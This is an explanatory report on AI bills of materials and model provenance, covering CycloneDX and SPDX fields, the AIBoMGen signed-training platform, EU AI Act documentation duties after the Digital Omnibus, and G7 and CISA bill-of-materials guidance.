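A customer who only sends requests to the team's endpoint can't compare weights and has to rely on documents, which is also where a regulator usually starts. The customer can ask for whatever its contract allows, which could include an AI bill of materials. A European regulator can ask for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Either document should record what a model came from, but the team could often complete it without knowing exactly which files those were.

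### A bill of materials for the team's model

The idea of an AI bill of materials comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a program. When someone finds a vulnerability in a component, a company with an inventory can quickly check whether it uses that component. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for AI suppliers to keep similar inventories of models and datasets. The two most widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for both.

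The table shows a short bill for the team's fine-tuned model in CycloneDX terms. The values are invented, and the digests and commit IDs are shortened to four characters.

| Field | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Dataset | Can a tool measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | machine-learning-model | machine-learning-model | data | Usually, from the files |
| Name | support-chat | example-7b | sample-conversations | No, somebody chooses it |
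| Version | 12 | Commit 6e0d | Commit b317 | A tool can look up a commit on the hub |
| SHA-256 | d617 | a93c | 81d4 | Yes, if it has the files |
| License | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | It can copy the license but not confirm that it is valid |
| Parent | example-7b | Unknown | Unknown | Only by observing the training job |
| Training data | sample-conversations | Unknown | Not applicable | Only by observing the training job |

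CycloneDX can also hold the base model's package URL, a standard identifier that contains the Hugging Face repository and commit. If the team cleaned the conversations before training, the bill needs another data entry for the cleaned file.

SPDX records much the same information as named relationships between components. The team could write that its model is "trainedOn" the dataset and "descendantOf" the base model. SPDX also has a "copiedTo" relationship, which could link the files on the hub to the copies in S3. However, the team could also enter a false relationship, and the file would still be valid.

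Some tools create a bill of materials after training by reading the model's page on Hugging Face. This is convenient, but the bill repeats any mistakes on the page, and most publishers there don't name a parent model. A tool has to observe the training to produce a more accurate and complete bill.

### AIBoMGen: a platform that writes the bill itself

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that produces a signed bill for every job. The researchers, from Ghent University and the research centre imec in Belgium, don't ask the engineer to describe the job. The platform runs it and records what happened:

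1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings through a restricted interface. The engineer can't upload a training script.
2. The platform runs its own training code in an isolated container.
3. It computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, and records the settings and the container image.
4. It puts the digests into an in-toto link, a signed record of the files that a step read and wrote.
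5. It writes a CycloneDX bill that refers to the link, then signs the bill.

A customer can upload the bill to the platform to check its signature and the link. The customer can also upload a file, such as the model, and compare its digest with the recorded one.

The researchers ran training jobs of 5 to 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds on average, while writing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of the job's length. That is about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. Larger files take longer to hash, so the bill would take longer to write for the team's 14-gigabyte model. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the weights would take about 14 seconds, still very little compared with fine-tuning.

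The evidence for security is weaker. The paper's abstract claims that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but the evaluation analyzes threats and countermeasures and reports no results from attempts to tamper with files. The claim is plausible for files changed after the platform has signed their digests.

### Why AIBoMGen doesn't accept training scripts

Suppose the platform lets the team upload its own script. The platform gives the script the dataset with digest 81d4, but the script ignores it, downloads a finished model from elsewhere and saves that as its output. The platform hashes the real input and output, so every digest in the signed bill is correct, but the bill falsely states that the model was trained on that dataset. A script could also try to alter files before the platform hashes them, or interfere with the signing.

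AIBoMGen avoids this by running only approved workflows. These currently cover classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. The team could not use it to fine-tune a language model unless the operator first added and vetted a suitable workflow. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments, which Atlas uses, could later allow custom scripts. A customer would then know which script ran, but someone would still have to read the script to find out what it did.

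Uploaded model files can contain code too. AIBoMGen loads Keras models in a mode that should block such code, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that this protection can fail and suggest moving to safer formats such as Safetensors.

The customer also has to trust the platform's operator, who holds the only signing key. The researchers imagine that a government consumer protection agency might back such a service. Their current version is a proof of concept, and each bill covers one training job. They leave linking bills into a full lineage to future work, so the bill would give the digest of the team's base model but not that model's history.

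SageMaker builds an unsigned lineage graph, so the paper's claim that SageMaker has no native support for provenance tracking is too strong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its documentation duties on providers. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duties differ between general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, or is a safety component of certain regulated products.

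The team's customer-service model would probably fall into neither category. Answering customers' questions isn't on the high-risk list. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. But the team would become the provider of a high-risk system if it adapted the same model to rank job applicants.

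| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Type and provenance of the data, and how the provider curated it | Origin of the data, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it |
| Training process | Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Development methods and steps, and main design choices |
| Models from other companies | No separate entry | Any pre-trained systems the provider used, and how it integrated or modified them |
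| Information passed on | Details of the model and its data, for companies that build on it | Instructions for use, for the organisations that use the system |
| Who can request the full documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | National authorities |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products |

For general-purpose models, Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the provider must document for regulators, and Annex XII lists what it must give to companies that build on its model (European Parliament and Council, 2024). According to the European Commission, the Annex XII information includes the model's license and the "type and provenance" of its training data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission. The template requires the names of large public datasets,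 so a summary could help someone judge whether the withdrawal of a dataset like LAION-5B affects a model.

The team may get much less than this from the publisher of its base model. The Act exempts providers from both annexes if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. An exempt publisher would still have to provide the public summary, but the team would have to look for everything else in the model card or ask the publisher for it.

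For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires documentation of the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and tests. If the team used its model to rank applicants, it would have to describe the base model and the changes the team had made. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the publisher of the conversations dataset might have no such obligation to the team.

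### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, the industry group Leaseurope reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says they did not roll back anything already in force. Providers of general-purpose models must therefore still meet the duties that began in August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027.

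A regulator can't yet demand the Act's high-risk documentation for a system that ranks job applicants. The team should still keep its records now, because a training job from 2026 may be impossible to reconstruct by December 2027. Once the duties apply, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

### Digests, signatures and copies in the Act

None of the provisions above requires a digest of the weights, a cryptographic signature on them or a record of each copy made between the hub and the server. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act does not require an AI bill of materials either. The Omnibus does not appear to have added any of these requirements, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists only changes to deadlines, prohibited uses, data processing to detect bias, and the AI Office's enforcement role.

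For a high-risk system, the Act requires the people responsible to date and sign the test reports, and the provider to sign a declaration that the system meets the rules. These signatures apply to the documents, so a test report could carry a genuine signature and still identify the model only as "version 12".

The European Commission's (2025) voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models covers more of the information needed to trace a model. Companies that sign it commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. In the code's documentation form, providers are asked to give evidence of a model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash. Those that fine-tuned another general-purpose model are also asked to name the original and its version, which Annex XI doesn't require.

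The Act also requires high-risk systems to be secure, with measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models where appropriate. Checking digests is an obvious measure, but the Act lets the provider choose which measures to use. Technical standards could be more specific. For now, the team could describe its base model as "example-7b, downloaded from Hugging Face" and probably satisfy Annex IV without knowing the commit.

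### Voluntary guidance from governments

Government cybersecurity agencies ask for digests much more directly. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 elements for an AI bill of materials, including a digest and license for each model and dataset and the signature of whoever wrote the bill. The group calls these elements "not mandatory", but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

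The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists a model's parent under "Model description", alongside its capabilities and limitations, rather than in its own field. If companies fill this in as free text, software will have trouble finding every model derived from a bad one. Friedman and Leiserson propose a separate field for lineage. They also distinguish between a model's supplier, which provided it to the company, and its origin, the organisation that made it. This would help the team record that it downloaded one company's model from another company's repository.

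The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries updated their general SBOM guidance in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds fields for digests, licenses and the author's signature to a 2021 list. It applies to AI software but has no extra fields for models or datasets. It defines a component's digest as the hash of an "executable" file and lets authors leave out files that are not code. A supplier could therefore arguably omit weights in Safetensors format, which contain no executable code. The G7 list is clearer here because it gives the hash of the weights as an example.

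An earlier guide from the NSA, CISA and partners, *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends that companies check datasets with cryptographic hashes, sign revisions and keep a signed, append-only record of changes.

| Document | Digests | Signatures | Lineage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 list for AI, May 2026 | Models and datasets | On the bill | Part of the model's description | Voluntary |
| CISA and partners' SBOM list, July 2026 | Software components | On the SBOM | Which component includes which | Voluntary |
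| NSA, CISA and partners' data guide, May 2025 | Datasets | On revisions of the data | Record of changes to the data | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Not required | On test reports and declarations | Described in documents | Binding |

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM for products with digital elements, according to CISA. The Act was written for software, so such an SBOM may not list the team's datasets.

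### Confidentiality, cost and unchecked documents

Many of the largest AI companies treat their training data and models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson accept that these fields will often be empty for the models that most people use, and they want the bill of materials to mark such gaps as "known unknowns". CISA's guidance also asks the author to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. This matters to a buyer because a supplier can check a parent model during a recall only if it knows which model that is, even if it has withheld the name.

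A supplier can also answer a narrow question without publishing everything. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid models trained on data collected without privacy protections. The company could ask the supplier for a certificate or an outside assessment instead of a list of sources. Nobody can work out a dataset's contents from its digest, but if the dataset is public, anyone with a copy can compute the same digest and learn that the supplier used it. A supplier that wants to hide which datasets it used would therefore have to withhold the digests too.

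Most of the cost of a bill of materials comes from finding out where old files came from, keeping the bill current and answering customers who each want a different format. Computing adds little, since AIBoMGen takes only a fraction of a second. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if governments require bills before the industry agrees on their contents, suppliers will have to present similar data in several ways and may oppose bills altogether. They propose starting with a contract term that requires suppliers to keep an internal inventory good enough to assess new risks quickly, and requiring a standard bill later. This seems sensible, although an inventory that customers never see is easier to neglect.

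The complaint that bills will become paperwork nobody checks is harder to answer. CISA's guidance states that a signature assures the recipient that the SBOM is the one its author created, but treats the SBOM's accuracy as out of scope. Friedman and Leiserson reply that software can easily check whether a bill exists and has the right structure, and that a buyer who finds a discrepancy may have grounds for a breach-of-contract claim. However, someone has to look for the discrepancy first. A customer that runs the weights on its own servers can compare their digests with the bill and configure its cluster to reject any model without a signed bill. A customer with only API access can't do either, but it could pick an entry from the bill, such as the base model with digest a93c, and ask the team to show the matching file and commit on the hub.
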